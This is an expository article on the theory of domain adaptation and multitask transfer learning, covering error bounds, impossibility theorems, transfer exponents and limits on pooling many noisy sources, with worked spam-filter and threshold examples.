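1. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the two tasks' true label distributions is at most the distance between their predicted label distributions, plus the distance from true to predicted labels within each task.
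2. The classifier computes its predictions from the features, so the predicted label distributions are no further apart than the feature distributions.
3. Within each task, the distance from true to predicted labels is at most the square root of the risk.
4. Together these give d_JS(labels) − d_JS(features) ≤ √R_s + √R_t. The square of the right-hand side is at most 2(R_s + R_t), which gives the result.

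With perfect alignment and positive shares of 0.5 and 0.1, the theorem gives a lower bound of about 0.07, much weaker than the 0.4 from the direct argument. In the two-interval example, half the labels are positive in both tasks, so the bound is 0 even though the errors sum to 1, as Zhao and colleagues point out. Alignment can therefore be unsafe even when the label shares are equal.

They also trained domain-adversarial networks on three sets of digit images with different label shares. Target accuracy rose quickly, peaked within ten iterations and then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept rising. They attributed the fall to too much alignment. However, they plotted ordinary training as a single horizontal line, which weakens the evidence because it doesn't show whether accuracy also falls without alignment. Ganin and colleagues had seen a similar slight decline on photographs of office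 objects, and it was much larger when they switched off the domain classifier.

### What no algorithm can guarantee

A cleverer algorithm might be expected to avoid these failures. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, showed that none can without further assumptions. Their learner has labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, and they considered three assumptions:

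- the inputs have a small HΔH-divergence
- λ is small, so some classifier in the hypothesis class does well on both tasks
- covariate shift holds, meaning that any given input has the same label probabilities in both tasks

They proved that covariate shift combined with only one of the other two assumptions is not enough, whatever the algorithm.

The two email users from earlier show why a small divergence does not guarantee a low target error. The source user's messages all have an even number of links and the target user's an odd number, but link-counting rules barely tell them apart, and the HΔH-divergence is only 0.04. Suppose the source user wants every message, and the target user wants either every message or none. Covariate shift holds in both cases, because a single rule fits both users ("nothing is spam" in the first case, "odd numbers of links are spam" in the second). The learner's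 data are also identical in both cases. If it flags a share q of the target messages as spam, its error is q in the first case and 1 − q in the second, so in one of them its error is at least 1/2. The two cases differ in λ, which is 0 in the first and 0.98 in the second.

A small λ alone is not enough either. Suppose the tasks use the same two intervals, without any feature map, and the target label is either always 1 or always 0. In each case some interval classifier is perfect on both tasks, so λ = 0, and covariate shift holds because no input occurs in both tasks. The source data are the same in the two cases, so the learner's target errors again sum to 1 across them. This example lacks the assumption that the divergence between the source and target input distributions is small.

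Assuming covariate shift added nothing in either example. When there are many more possible inputs than sampled ones, the same input rarely appears in both samples, so almost any labels are consistent with the assumption. An upper bound that Zhao and colleagues proposed, which replaces λ with the difference between the two labelling rules, fails when odd numbers of links are spam for both users. The difference is then 0, and the bound puts the target error of a filter that flags nothing at 0.02 or less, but the true error is 1. They state the bound for any hypothesis class, but the lemma behind it only covers predictors within the class, and "odd numbers of links are spam" is outside the class of link-counting rules.

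The theorems also apply to reweighting the source to resemble the target. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues constructed pairs of problems whose training data are indistinguishable, but where reweighting greatly improves the result for one problem and badly damages it for the other.

Stronger assumptions allow some guarantees, but Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* shows that even under very strong assumptions, the total amount of data needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. In some settings, most of that data can be unlabelled target inputs, and the number of source labels needed depends on the VC dimension in the usual way. Most published guarantees still contain something the learner can't check. About two-thirds of the bounds tabulated in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) include a term that cannot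 be estimated.

### Aligning labels as well as inputs

One response is to match the features separately for each label. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) takes this approach and argues that matching the overall features while minimising source error is "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ. In the example with positive shares of 0.5 and 0.1, weighting source positives by 0.2 and source negatives by 1.8 makes the label shares equal and removes the 40 per cent penalty. The learner first has to estimate the target shares without target labels. Reweighting would not help in the two-interval example, because the label shares there are already equal.

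*Joint Distribution Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation* (Li, Pu and colleagues, 2026) aligns the two tasks' joint distributions of inputs and labels. Each task may have classes that the other lacks, so the method also has to separate out target inputs that belong to unknown classes. Measuring the distance between the joint distributions requires target labels, for which the method substitutes the classifier's predictions, starting with the most confident. The paper reports better results than 24 earlier methods on six image datasets.

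Using predicted labels can hide the error that joint alignment is meant to prevent. In the two-interval example, after the bad map is applied, a classifier with no source errors predicts label 1 for feature values above 1/2 on both tasks. The joint distributions of features and predicted labels then match exactly, although every target prediction is wrong. The method relies on the first confident predictions being mostly right, which is plausible when ordinary training does fairly well on the target.

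### Measuring disagreement instead

Another response leaves the classifier alone and uses a critic, like Rosenfeld and Garg's, to estimate how badly it will do. For a classifier h and critic c, the disagreement discrepancy is

Δ(h, c) = R_t(h, c) − R_s(h, c),

the rate of disagreement on the target minus the rate on the source. Mishra and Liu give the resulting bound in a general form:

R_t(h) ≤ R_s(h) + Δ(h, c) + √((n_s + 4n_t) log(1/δ) / (2 n_s n_t)) + λ,

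where δ is the allowed probability of failure. With 5,000 inputs from each task and 95 per cent confidence, the square-root term is about 0.04. The corresponding term for the review classifiers was 9.7, because that bound had to hold for every classifier in the class at once.

The bound requires the critic's discrepancy to be at least as large as the true labels'. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that this should hold because the critic is trained to make a particular classifier look bad, whereas nobody chose the true labels for that purpose. They also assume that one labelling rule fits both tasks, which sets λ to 0.

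Such estimates can become too optimistic after domain-adversarial training, as the two intervals show. Once the bad map has made the source and target features identical, every critic disagrees with the classifier equally often on both tasks, so Δ is 0. The estimated target error is then close to 0, but the true error is 1. If the critic worked on the original inputs, it could agree with the classifier everywhere on (−1, 0) and disagree everywhere on (1, 2). The bound would then be at least 1, which is valid but useless.

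Training the critic adds another risk. The number of disagreements is hard to optimise directly, so training uses a smooth substitute. According to *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025), the wrong substitute can produce a critic that disagrees less than it could. The bound then looks tighter but may be lower than the true error.

### Comparisons with ordinary training

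The best-known benchmark comparison is DomainBed, a test suite that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released in 2020. They compared alignment and other specialised methods with ordinary training on the pooled sources under the same conditions. When they tuned every method with equal care, ordinary training did about as well as the rest. This is only indirect evidence about domain-adversarial training as described above, because DomainBed tests domain generalisation, in which the learner has several sources but no target inputs.

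Some recent work in that setting has moved away from aligning inputs. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (Cao, Liu and Chen, 2026) uses DomainBed's setup to study sources with different label shares. In its example, one hospital has mostly pneumonia cases and another has mostly enlarged hearts, so alignment may match the features of one disease to those of the other. The method deliberately leaves the input distributions unaligned. It pushes different classes apart and matches each class's average prediction across the sources, which is possible because every source has labels.

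A few target labels can resolve ambiguity that unlabelled inputs leave. In the two-interval example, a single labelled target input distinguishes the good map from the bad one. In their traffic-sign experiment, Ganin and colleagues added ten labelled photographs for each of the 43 kinds of sign. They got the best results by combining these with the computer-generated signs and about 31,000 unlabelled photographs.

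## Threshold classifiers: a measure that depends on the direction of transfer

Most of the divergences described so far add a fixed amount to the bound on target error, however much source data there is. They also have the same value in both directions of transfer, although domain-adversarial training between house numbers and handwritten digits helped in only one. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, proposed a measure that avoids both problems. The simplest example uses classifiers that split a line at a cut-off.

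A threshold classifier labels every input above its cut-off positive and every other input negative. Suppose source inputs are uniform on [0, 2], target inputs are uniform on [0, 1], and the true cut-off is 1/2 in both tasks, with no noise in the labels. A classifier with its cut-off at 1 mislabels the inputs between 1/2 and 1, which make up a quarter of the source and half of the target. Its two error rates differ by 1/4, the largest difference any cut-off gives, so the divergence measured against the true classifier is 1/4. (Comparing all pairs of cut-offs, as in the bound for product reviews, gives 1/2.) The bound on target error is then the source error plus 1/4, even with unlimited source data.

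Yet source data locate the cut-off almost as well as target data do. About half of the source examples fall in [0, 1], where they have the same distribution as target examples, so 1,000 source examples locate it about as well as 500 target examples. A threshold classifier's target error is also at most twice its source error. One that errs on 1 per cent of the source therefore errs on at most 2 per cent of the target, whereas the divergence bound allows 26 per cent. Moving the true cut-off towards 0 raises the divergence to nearly 1/2 but leaves the factor of two unchanged. The divergence is large because it includes classifiers that a learner would rule out with a reasonable amount of source data.

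### The transfer exponent

Write E_s(h) and E_t(h) for the excess risks of a classifier h on the source and the target. A number ρ is a transfer exponent from source to target if there is a constant C such that

E_t(h)^ρ ≤ C · E_s(h) for every h in the hypothesis class.

If this holds for one value of ρ, it also holds for every larger value, so the smallest is the most informative. In the example, ρ = 1 and C = 2. With C = 1 instead, a source excess risk of 0.01 guarantees a target excess risk of at most 0.01 when ρ = 1, 0.1 when ρ = 2 and about 0.22 when ρ = 3. For any ρ, the bound falls to zero as the source excess risk does, but it falls more slowly when ρ is large.

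The marginal transfer exponent replaces each excess risk with the rate at which h disagrees with the source's best classifier. Measuring disagreement takes no labels, so a learner with a good source classifier can study it on unlabelled target inputs. The two exponents coincide when labels have no noise. With noise, ρ is at most the marginal exponent divided by β, a number between 0 and 1 that describes the source labels. When β = 1, a classifier with a small excess risk must agree with the best one almost everywhere, but when β = 0 it may disagree often, because the labels are nearly random where the two disagree.

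### Hard one way, easy the other

The true cut-off is now 0, and target inputs are uniform on [−1, 1]. Source inputs cover the same range but thin out near the cut-off, with density proportional to |x|^(ρ−1). A classifier with cut-off t > 0 mislabels the inputs between 0 and t. These make up t/2 of the target but only t^ρ/2 of the source, so the transfer exponent is exactly ρ.

At ρ = 3, a classifier with its cut-off at 0.1 gets 1 in 2,000 source inputs wrong and 1 in 20 target inputs. The source has plenty of examples, but few lie near the correct cut-off. Swapping the source and target also swaps these error rates, and the exponent becomes 1/3. In Hanneke and Kpotufe's version, the density thins out on only one side of the cut-off, and the exponent in the easy direction is 1.

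They call an exponent below 1 super-transfer, because source examples are then more informative than the same number of target examples. This can happen when source inputs are concentrated near the cut-off. With a source density proportional to |x|^(−1/2), the exponent is 1/2, and 1,000 source examples locate the cut-off about as well as half a million target examples. It can also happen when source labels are cleaner, for example when the source data come from a controlled laboratory and the target data are noisy real-world data.

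A score in *Quantifying Cross-Lingual Transfer in Paralinguistic Speech Tasks* (2026) could reveal something similar in practice. It compares the gain from adding speech data in another language with the gain from adding the same amount in the target language. A value above 1 means that the other language helps more. However, the score compares the gains at one sample size, while ρ describes how the comparison changes as the samples grow.

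### What a source example is worth

In the thinning example, the cut-offs 0 and t give different labels only to inputs between them. About n_s · t^ρ/2 source examples and n_t · t/2 target examples fall there. If both numbers are well below 1, a learner has probably seen no example that distinguishes the two cut-offs. The best error that any learner can guarantee therefore shrinks like the smaller of n_s^(−1/ρ) and 1/n_t.

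Hanneke and Kpotufe proved a general version for classes of finite VC dimension V. When source and target have the same noise parameter β, the minimax rate, meaning the best worst-case speed at which any method's excess risk can fall, is

min{ (V/n_s)^(1/((2−β)ρ)), (V/n_t)^(1/(2−β)) },

up to constants and logarithms. Their lower bound assumes ρ ≥ 1. With target data alone, the excess risk falls like 1/n_t at β = 1 and like 1/√n_t at β = 0. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, write the same rate, leaving out V, as

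(n_s^(1/ρ) + n_t)^(−1/(2−β)).

The source therefore counts as n_s^(1/ρ) extra target examples, its effective sample size. In round numbers, again up to constants:

| Transfer exponent ρ | Worth of 1,000 source examples | Worth of 1,000,000 source examples | Source examples needed to match 1,000 target examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000,000 | 32 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
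| 2 | 32 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000,000,000 |

In the two-means problem, even unlimited source data was only as useful as a fixed number of target values. Here, adding source data keeps helping because both tasks have the same best classifier, but at ρ = 3 it takes a thousand times as much source data to match ten times as much target data.

A similar result holds when the inputs match but the source labels carry a weaker signal near the boundary. Cai and Wei's *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification* (2019) measures this weakening with a relative signal exponent, which is 1 when the signals are equally strong. With one input variable and a label probability that changes at a bounded rate, raising the exponent from 1 to 2 reduces the effective size of a million source examples to about 4,000.

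A learner that uses only the more informative dataset achieves the same rate as one that combines both. The sum n_s^(1/ρ) + n_t is at most twice its larger term, so ignoring the other dataset loses at most half of the effective sample size and at most doubles the guaranteed error, though a doubling can matter a great deal in practice.

### Choosing without knowing the exponent

Which dataset is better depends on ρ, which the learner does not know. The learner can train one classifier on each dataset and keep whichever does better on held-out target examples, but it may choose wrongly because the held-out sample is also small. *Help Me Help You* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2024) gives an example with one possible input, whose label is slightly more likely to be positive than negative in both tasks. Suppose the probability of a positive label is 0.52 and the source dataset is large enough to identify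 the more likely label. With 100 target examples for training and another 100 for validation, negatives outnumber positives in both samples about one time in ten. The learner then discards the correct source classifier and keeps the target classifier, which has an excess risk of 0.04.

A better method shortlists the classifiers whose error on the source sample is close to the minimum, then picks the one with the lowest error on the target sample. For noise-free thresholds, the shortlist is every cut-off between the highest negative source example and the lowest positive one. If that gap runs from −0.012 to 0.014, and the gap in the target sample runs from −0.030 to 0.008, the learner picks a cut-off between −0.012 and 0.008. The result is at least as precise as either sample alone allows.

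With noisy labels, the shortlist needs a tolerance, which the learner can calculate from the data, the VC dimension and an allowed probability of failure. The argument that this method achieves the minimax rate, up to logarithmic factors, has three steps.

1. The best classifier, which the tasks share, is very likely to be on the shortlist.
2. Everything on the shortlist has a small source excess risk, so the transfer exponent limits its target excess risk, even though the learner never uses the value of ρ.
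3. Because the best classifier is on the shortlist, choosing the lowest target error there is also about as good as learning from target data alone.

Minimising target error among classifiers with nearly minimal source error resembles fine-tuning, in which training on source data fixes most of a network and target data are used to choose among the remaining predictors. This method fails badly if none of the classifiers with nearly minimal source error does well on the target. Minimising source error among classifiers with nearly minimal target error is safer, because it keeps the guarantee of learning from target data alone, up to constants, even when the source is misleading.

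Pooling the two samples is near-optimal when β = 1 and the source and target share a best classifier. With noisier labels, pooling can do harm even if they still share one. Hanneke and Kpotufe constructed an example of this in which the source sample size is far larger than the square of the target sample size. Pooling then gives an expected excess risk of at least 1/4, while training on the target data alone does well.

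Shortlists can also help a learner decide which labels to buy. In another procedure from Hanneke and Kpotufe, the learner spends equal amounts on source and target labels and doubles the spending each round. It stops when the target sample guarantees the desired error ε, or when every classifier on the source shortlist agrees with the source-trained classifier on all but a fraction ε/4 of a large set of unlabelled target inputs. For thresholds, the learner can do the second check by counting how many of those inputs fall in the source gap. The total cost is close to that of buying only source labels or only target labels, whichever is cheaper, and the learner never estimates an exponent. But the second check relies on the source and target sharing a best classifier, since unlabelled inputs would not reveal if they had different ones.

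### When the best classifiers differ

If the source's best classifier is not optimal on the target, it has zero excess risk on the source but positive excess risk on the target, so ρ is infinite under the definition above. Hanneke and Kpotufe instead measure target risk relative to the source's best classifier. This often gives a finite exponent, but it adds that classifier's target excess risk to the source side of the bound.

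Suppose target inputs are uniform on [0, 1], the target's cut-off is 0.50 and the source's is 0.55. The extra term is then 0.05, and no amount of source data reduces it. With clean labels, training on a few dozen target examples gives a lower error. A safeguard is to keep the source-trained classifier unless its error on the target sample exceeds the target-trained classifier's by more than a set margin. Ordinary validation has no such margin, so noise can cause it to drop a good source.

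*Reweighting for Transfer Classification* (Chen and Feng, 2026) calculates how a disagreement between boundaries limits the value of source data in a particular family of problems. The source boundary is tilted by up to τ relative to the target's, and s is the strength of the part of the source signal that points in the right direction. In this family, n_s source examples are worth about n_s·s²/(1 + n_s·τ²) target examples, which never exceeds s²/τ². With s = 1 and τ = 0.1, ignoring constants, 1,000 source examples are worth about 91 target examples, and a million are worth just under 100.

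### When one dataset is not enough

Using only the better dataset is optimal in the worst case over all pairs of tasks with a given ρ, but on some pairs a learner can do much better. In an example from *Help Me Help You*, each input has two coordinates, and the output is the first coordinate plus noise. The learner can predict with a multiple of either coordinate but cannot combine them. In the source, the two coordinates are always equal, so the learner cannot tell from source data which one matters. In the target, they are independent, so the second does not help predict the output.

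A learner with only a million source examples may pick the wrong coordinate and have an excess risk of about 2, while one with only 20 target examples has an excess risk of about 0.05. With both, the target examples will almost always identify the right coordinate and the source examples then determine the multiple, reducing the excess risk to about one in a million. The transfer exponent does not reflect this gain because it depends on every classifier that is good on the source, including those that a little target data would eliminate. Hanneke and Kpotufe proved that such gains are impossible for convex classes with convex losses, which include ordinary linear regression. They are also absent for one-sided thresholds.

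When the task is to learn a whole curve, combining source and target data can help even if the source density thins out. Zhou and Yang (2025), in *On a synergistic learning phenomenon in nonparametric domain adaptation*, studied a smooth regression function whose source inputs become scarce near one end of the range. If they become scarce fast enough, and the target sample is smaller than the source sample but not too much smaller, the two datasets together achieve a faster rate of convergence than the better one alone. The target data fill in the sparse end, and the larger source sample improves the estimate elsewhere. A threshold depends on what happens near a single point, so the two datasets cannot complement each other by covering different parts of the range.

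### Other distances on the same examples

Several common measures also compare source and target inputs:

- The density ratio is the target density divided by the source density at each input.
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio over the target.
- Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the ratio's average over the target, so it gives more weight to places where the source is thin.
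- Wasserstein distance is the average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

For the two threshold examples, with ρ = 3 in the second, these measures come out as follows:

| Source → target | Divergence from the true classifier | Largest density ratio | KL | Rényi | Wasserstein | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [0, 2] → uniform on [0, 1] | 0.25 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1 |
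| Uniform on [0, 1] → uniform on [0, 2] | 0.25 | infinite | infinite | infinite | 0.50 | 1 |
| Thinning → uniform | 0.19 | infinite | 0.90 | infinite | 0.25 | 3 |
| Uniform → thinning | 0.19 | 3 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 1/3 |

The divergence and the Wasserstein distance do not change with direction. The other measures do, but they do not depend on the hypothesis class. In the second row, half of the target inputs lie where the source has none, so three of the measures are infinite. Transfer is still easy because the source covers the cut-off. A bounded density ratio guarantees ρ = 1 if the label probabilities match and the class contains the ideal classifier, but ρ can also be 1 when the ratio is unbounded, as in the second row.

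An infinite Rényi divergence is a problem when source examples are weighted by the density ratio. According to *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019), a classifier trained this way converges only if the expected squared weight is finite. In the thinning example, the expected squared weight becomes infinite at ρ = 2, where a million unweighted source examples are still as useful as about 1,000 target examples.

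The term "transfer exponent" comes from an earlier measure that also ignores the hypothesis class. In *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, Kpotufe and Martinet (2018) compared how much probability the source and target put in small balls around each target input. Their measure is 0 in the easiest case. It stays finite when the target inputs lie on a plane inside a cube of source inputs, even though density ratios do not exist there. It is infinite for transfer from the plane to the cube, because data from the plane do not cover the cube.

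### From theory to measurement

Hardly anyone measures ρ on real tasks. Like estimating λ, measuring ρ requires target labels. There must be enough of them to find the target risk of every classifier that does well on the source, and to repeat this for ever smaller source errors. Hanneke and Kpotufe describe the more general measures in their later paper as impractical to estimate too. The exponent also describes only large-sample behaviour. If the source density falls like exp(−1/|x|) near the cut-off, no finite ρ exists, but a million source examples still locate the cut-off to within about 0.1, roughly as well as 20 target examples.

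Theorists still use this measure. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (2025) studies problems in which false alarms and missed cases count separately, and gives each kind of error its own exponent.

The closest measured analogues of ρ come from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) measured how much extra data a model of the same size would need to reach the same loss without pre-training. When fine-tuning data were scarce, this quantity followed a power law in model size and fine-tuning dataset size. They suggest that the fitted exponents partly reflect how close the two distributions are in one direction. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fits a "transfer gap", the part of the loss that more pre-training would not remove, and interprets it as a directed measure of proximity.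 Both measures depend on the model and how it was trained, whereas ρ is a property of the two tasks and the hypothesis class.

Direct measurements support the idea that transfer depends on direction. *ATLAS* (2025), a study of multilingual training, found no significant correlation across language pairs between how much the first language helps the second and how much the second helps the first. French and Spanish helped each other about equally, but transfer between Chinese and Farsi was highly asymmetric.

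## Many tasks with one best classifier: what the data alone cannot reveal

When one source and one target share a best classifier, a learner can combine their data about as well as if it knew the transfer exponent ρ, which measures how quickly the error on the target must shrink as the error on the source shrinks. Many applications have hundreds or thousands of sources. If all of them share the target's best classifier, pooling their data seems safe, and the error should fall as the number of sources grows.

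Hanneke and Kpotufe's no-free-lunch theorem for multitask learning, which they posted in 2020 and published in 2022, describes collections of sources that would give a very small target error to anyone who knew which sources were informative. Without that knowledge, no procedure can guarantee a better rate than the target data alone allow. Most earlier bounds for T sources with n examples each contained either a term that shrank as n grew but not as T grew, or a divergence that never vanished. The theorem shows that better proofs could not have removed this limit in general.

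### A hundred careful users

The proof uses only two inputs. Every classifier gives the first input the same label, so the learner only has to choose a label for the second. In the spam example, the first input could be an invoice, which every rule keeps. The second could be a newsletter, which one rule keeps and another flags. Each source is one user's labelled mail. Suppose keeping newsletters is the better rule for every user, so all the tasks share a best classifier.

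Some users are careful and always mark newsletters "keep". The others are careless and label them almost at random, choosing "keep" 50.001 per cent of the time. There are 100 careful users and 10 million careless ones, and each has labelled five newsletters. The target is a new careful user who has labelled nothing. A learner that could identify one careful user could label newsletters correctly after seeing that user's first label.

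Looking for people whose five labels agree does not single out the careful users. All 100 careful users give five matching labels, but so does one careless user in 16. About 312,500 careless users choose "keep" all five times, and about as many choose "spam" all five times. These two counts typically differ by about 800 in either direction by chance, so the extra 100 can't be detected.

Counting all the labels is not much better. The careful users add 500 to the surplus of "keep" over "spam", and the careless users' slight preference adds about 1,000, but chance typically moves the surplus by about 7,000. A majority vote therefore picks the right rule about 58 per cent of the time. Even a learner that knows everything about the problem except who is careful and which rule is better can pick the right rule only about 59 per cent of the time, using the best possible test.

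In the general construction, the target may have n_t labelled examples, but their labels are too noisy to identify the best classifier. No adaptive procedure can then guarantee an excess risk below a constant times n_t^(−1/(2−β)), where β describes the label noise. With no target labels, the limit is a constant. The proof gives only a loose lower bound on the probability of the bad outcome, about 1 in 97,000. In the newsletter example, the probability is 41 per cent.

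Whether this counts as failure depends on which tasks are scored. The wrong rule barely raises the error rate for a careless user, whose labels are nearly random anyway. A joint filter with the wrong rule would have an excess risk on newsletters of only about 0.00003, averaged over all ten million users, yet it would get every newsletter wrong for the careful users. Hanneke and Kpotufe note that many guarantees for multitask learning cover only the average risk. They argue for treating each task as a separate target, because the best way to combine the same datasets can differ from one target to another.

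### What an informed learner could achieve

The oracle rate is the best worst-case rate for a learner who knows every source's transfer exponent. Sort the datasets from the smallest exponent to the largest, with the target's own data included at ρ = 1. Let N_j be the number of examples in the first j datasets and ρ_j the exponent of the j-th. Up to constants and logarithms, the oracle rate is

min over j of N_j^(−1/((2−β)ρ_j)).

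The lower bound behind this formula assumes that no source has an exponent below 1.

Suppose there are ten sources with ρ = 1 and a thousand with ρ = 2, each with 1,000 examples. The ten closest sources are together worth about 10,000 target examples. All 1,010 sources contain about a million examples, but under the formula, with an exponent of 2, they are worth only the square root of that, about 1,000 target examples. An informed learner can stop after the first ten. The more distant sources would start to help only if there were about 100,000 of them.

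There are 2^(T+1) ways to choose which datasets to include, but the formula considers only T + 1 of them, one for each cut-off in the sorted list. Using the formula requires knowing the order, which the data may not reveal.

### Label noise and pooling

The noise condition limits how much a classifier can differ from the best one without a noticeable cost. For a given β between 0 and 1, there must be a constant C such that every classifier h satisfies

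share of inputs where h and the best classifier disagree ≤ C · (excess risk of h)^β.

At β = 0, the condition allows any labels, including ones that are almost coin flips. At β = 1, the excess risk must be at least proportional to the disagreement. The β = 1 condition holds, for example, if the best classifier's label is wrong at most 40 per cent of the time on every input. Each disagreement then adds at least 0.2 to the expected number of mistakes, so C = 5.

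The constant C matters as well as β. The careless users satisfy the condition at β = 1, but only with C = 50,000, because the wrong rule disagrees with the best one on every newsletter yet has an excess risk of only 0.00002. Guarantees for β = 1 contain C, so they are of little use when C is this large.

Hanneke and Kpotufe showed that when β = 1 and C is moderate, pooling all the data is nearly as good as the oracle, whichever task is the target. Sources can still differ in how often they include the inputs that matter, but none can add a large number of nearly random labels to the pool.

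For smaller β, the result depends on how common the close sources are. Suppose a share α of the pooled examples comes from close sources, and the pooled classifier has average excess risk e over the whole pool. Because all the sources share a best classifier, the pooled classifier's excess risk cannot be negative on any of them. Its average excess risk on the close sources is therefore at most e/α, and the transfer exponent converts this bound into a bound on its excess risk on the target.

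With T datasets of equal size, of which j are close, the resulting bound treats the n·j close examples as if there were only

n · j · (j/T)^(1−β)

of them, again up to constants and logarithms. At β = 1 nothing is lost. If half of the sources are close, the loss is at most a factor of two, however large T is. In the newsletter example, the careful users' 500 labels count for only 0.005. But the value of the careful labels rises with the square of the number of careful users. With 3,000 of them instead of 100, still only 0.03 per cent of the total, a majority vote would be right about 99 per cent of the time.

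This argument assumes that the distant sources are merely uninformative. Hanneke and Kpotufe contrast it with results on adversarial corruption, where someone can change the best classifier for up to half of the datasets. In that setting, no procedure can guarantee a rate better than 1/n, however many datasets there are.

### Using a ranking

At any noise level, a learner who knows the order of the sources, but not their exponents or β, can match the oracle rate up to logarithms. The procedure extends the shortlists that work for a single source:

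1. Sort the datasets from the closest to the most distant.
2. For each j, pool the first j datasets and shortlist every classifier whose error on that pool is close to the minimum.
3. Return any classifier that appears on all the shortlists.

As with a single source, the shared best classifier is very likely to be on every shortlist. The classifier that the procedure returns is also on the shortlist for the oracle's cut-off, so it is about as good as the oracle's choice, although the learner never finds out where that cut-off is.

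In the newsletter example, a ranking would put the 100 careful users first. Their 500 labels are all "keep", which rules out the other classifier before the careless users' labels enter the pool.

The ranking can be approximate. Misordering sources on the same side of the oracle's cut-off does no harm. Swapping sources whose exponents differ by at most a small amount adds no more than that amount to the exponent in the guarantee.

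In some problems the ranking comes from the way the data arrive. If a distribution drifts over time, the most recent examples are probably the most relevant. The procedure's error can then fall towards zero even if each time step provides only one example and the total variation distance between consecutive distributions is fixed. The best classifier must still stay the same, and enough past examples must have small exponents.

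### More data per task

More labels per user make a coincidence less likely. With 20 newsletters each, only about ten of the 10 million careless users would choose "keep" every time, and about ten would choose "spam" every time, so the 100 careful users would be easy to see. Hiding them again would take about 330 billion careless users, because each additional label doubles the number required.

The original theorem also holds only when n, the number of examples per task, is below a limit, however many tasks there are. When β is above 0, a source can have nearly random labels on an input only if that input is rare. Careless users must therefore receive few newsletters, and fewer still as their labels get closer to random. Very few careless users then have samples made up entirely of newsletters with the same label. Once n reaches 2/β − 1, adding careless users no longer produces enough of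 these samples to hide the careful users. The theorem therefore covers at most 18 examples per task at β = 0.1 and at most two at β = 0.5.

It remained possible that a learner with more examples per task could compare and rank the sources itself. Hanneke and Xu (2026), in *When More Data Doesn't Help*, showed that this is not always possible, no matter how many examples n each task has. In their construction, the better sources are very noisy too, so no single dataset stands out.

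Take β = 0.5, ten messages per user and 10 billion users, of whom about 4.6 million are "fair" and the rest "noisy". The target has the same distribution as the fair users, and there are no separate target data. With C = 2, their construction gives these values:

| | Fair users | Noisy users |
|---|---|---|
| Share of messages that are newsletters | 2% | 0.04% |
| Newsletter labels that are right | 50.25% | 50.005% |

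Most users of either kind have no newsletter among their ten messages. A learner who knew which users were fair could pool only their labels and would choose the wrong rule less than one time in a million. Pooling everyone's labels gives the wrong rule about 8 per cent of the time, and the best possible test does so about 3 per cent of the time.

Hanneke and Xu proved that no adaptive procedure can beat a constant times (n√T)^(−1/(2−β)) on problems of this kind. The oracle rate is faster because the number of fair sources is much larger than √T. Ignoring constants, the adaptive bound in the example is about 0.0001 and the oracle rate is about 0.000008.

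The new limit falls as T grows, unlike the original. Pooling nearly reaches it with the smallest number of tasks the proof allows. The new result therefore rules out matching the oracle for any n, but it does not show that extra sources are useless to a learner who cannot tell them apart.

Both theorems still need a number of tasks that grows at least exponentially with n. Hanneke and Xu require at least n^(nβ/(1−β)) tasks, which grows even faster than an ordinary exponential:

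| Examples per task | Careless users needed to hide 100 careful ones | Tasks required by Hanneke and Xu at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 million | 3,125 |
| 10 | 320 million | 10 billion |
| 20 | 330 billion | about 10^26 |
| 50 | about 3.5 × 10^20 | about 10^85 |

The middle column extends the newsletter example, which has β = 0, on the assumption that the careless users' preference for the right label weakens as their number grows. The original proof has much stricter conditions, which require more than 10^27 tasks at β = 0.5 and n = 2.

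### How much this matters in practice

Few real collections are near these sizes. Suppose ten of 50 sources are close to the target, and each source has 1,000 examples. Even at β = 0, the pooling bound counts the 10,000 close examples as only 2,000. That is a substantial loss, but 2,000 examples may still be far more than the target has. Hanneke and Xu note that pooling is nearly as good as the oracle whenever T grows no faster than a power of log n, and they acknowledge that exponentially many tasks are unrealistic.

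The theorems are most relevant to collections with very many contributors and a few labels from each, such as user feedback or crowdsourced annotation. Even there, they apply only if the informative sources are extremely rare and the others are almost uninformative without being misleading. If labels from the other sources systematically favor a different answer, the tasks no longer share a best classifier, and the problem can be hard with far fewer tasks. In the two-means problem, two sources with different means were enough to put an uninformed learner at a large disadvantage.

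The results rule out a general-purpose algorithm that matches the oracle on every collection of datasets with a shared best classifier. Such a guarantee requires information beyond the data. Hanneke and Xu suggest information about how clean each dataset is, or how well each source matches the target. This could come from records of how each dataset was collected, and an approximate ranking is enough.

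Knowing how the sources group together can also help. Chakraborty and Maity, who study sources with different means, find that selection gets easier when many sources fall into a few clusters, or when the uninformative ones are far enough away for a test to eliminate them. Clusters would also solve the newsletter problem. Suppose the users work for companies with 100 employees each, and all the careful users work for the same one. The learner could identify that company without being told which it is, because its 500 labels would all be identical, which would practically never happen by chance at any other company.

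### The best rate without side information

Nobody yet knows the best rate that an adaptive procedure can guarantee in general, or which procedure achieves it. Pooling is nearly optimal in Hanneke and Xu's main construction, but it can do poorly elsewhere. Suppose one source has 100 labels that are right 90 per cent of the time, and 1,000 other sources each have 100 labels set by coin flips. Pooling picks the right rule only about 60 per cent of the time, although the informative source is easy to spot because 100 coin flips almost never split 90 to 10.

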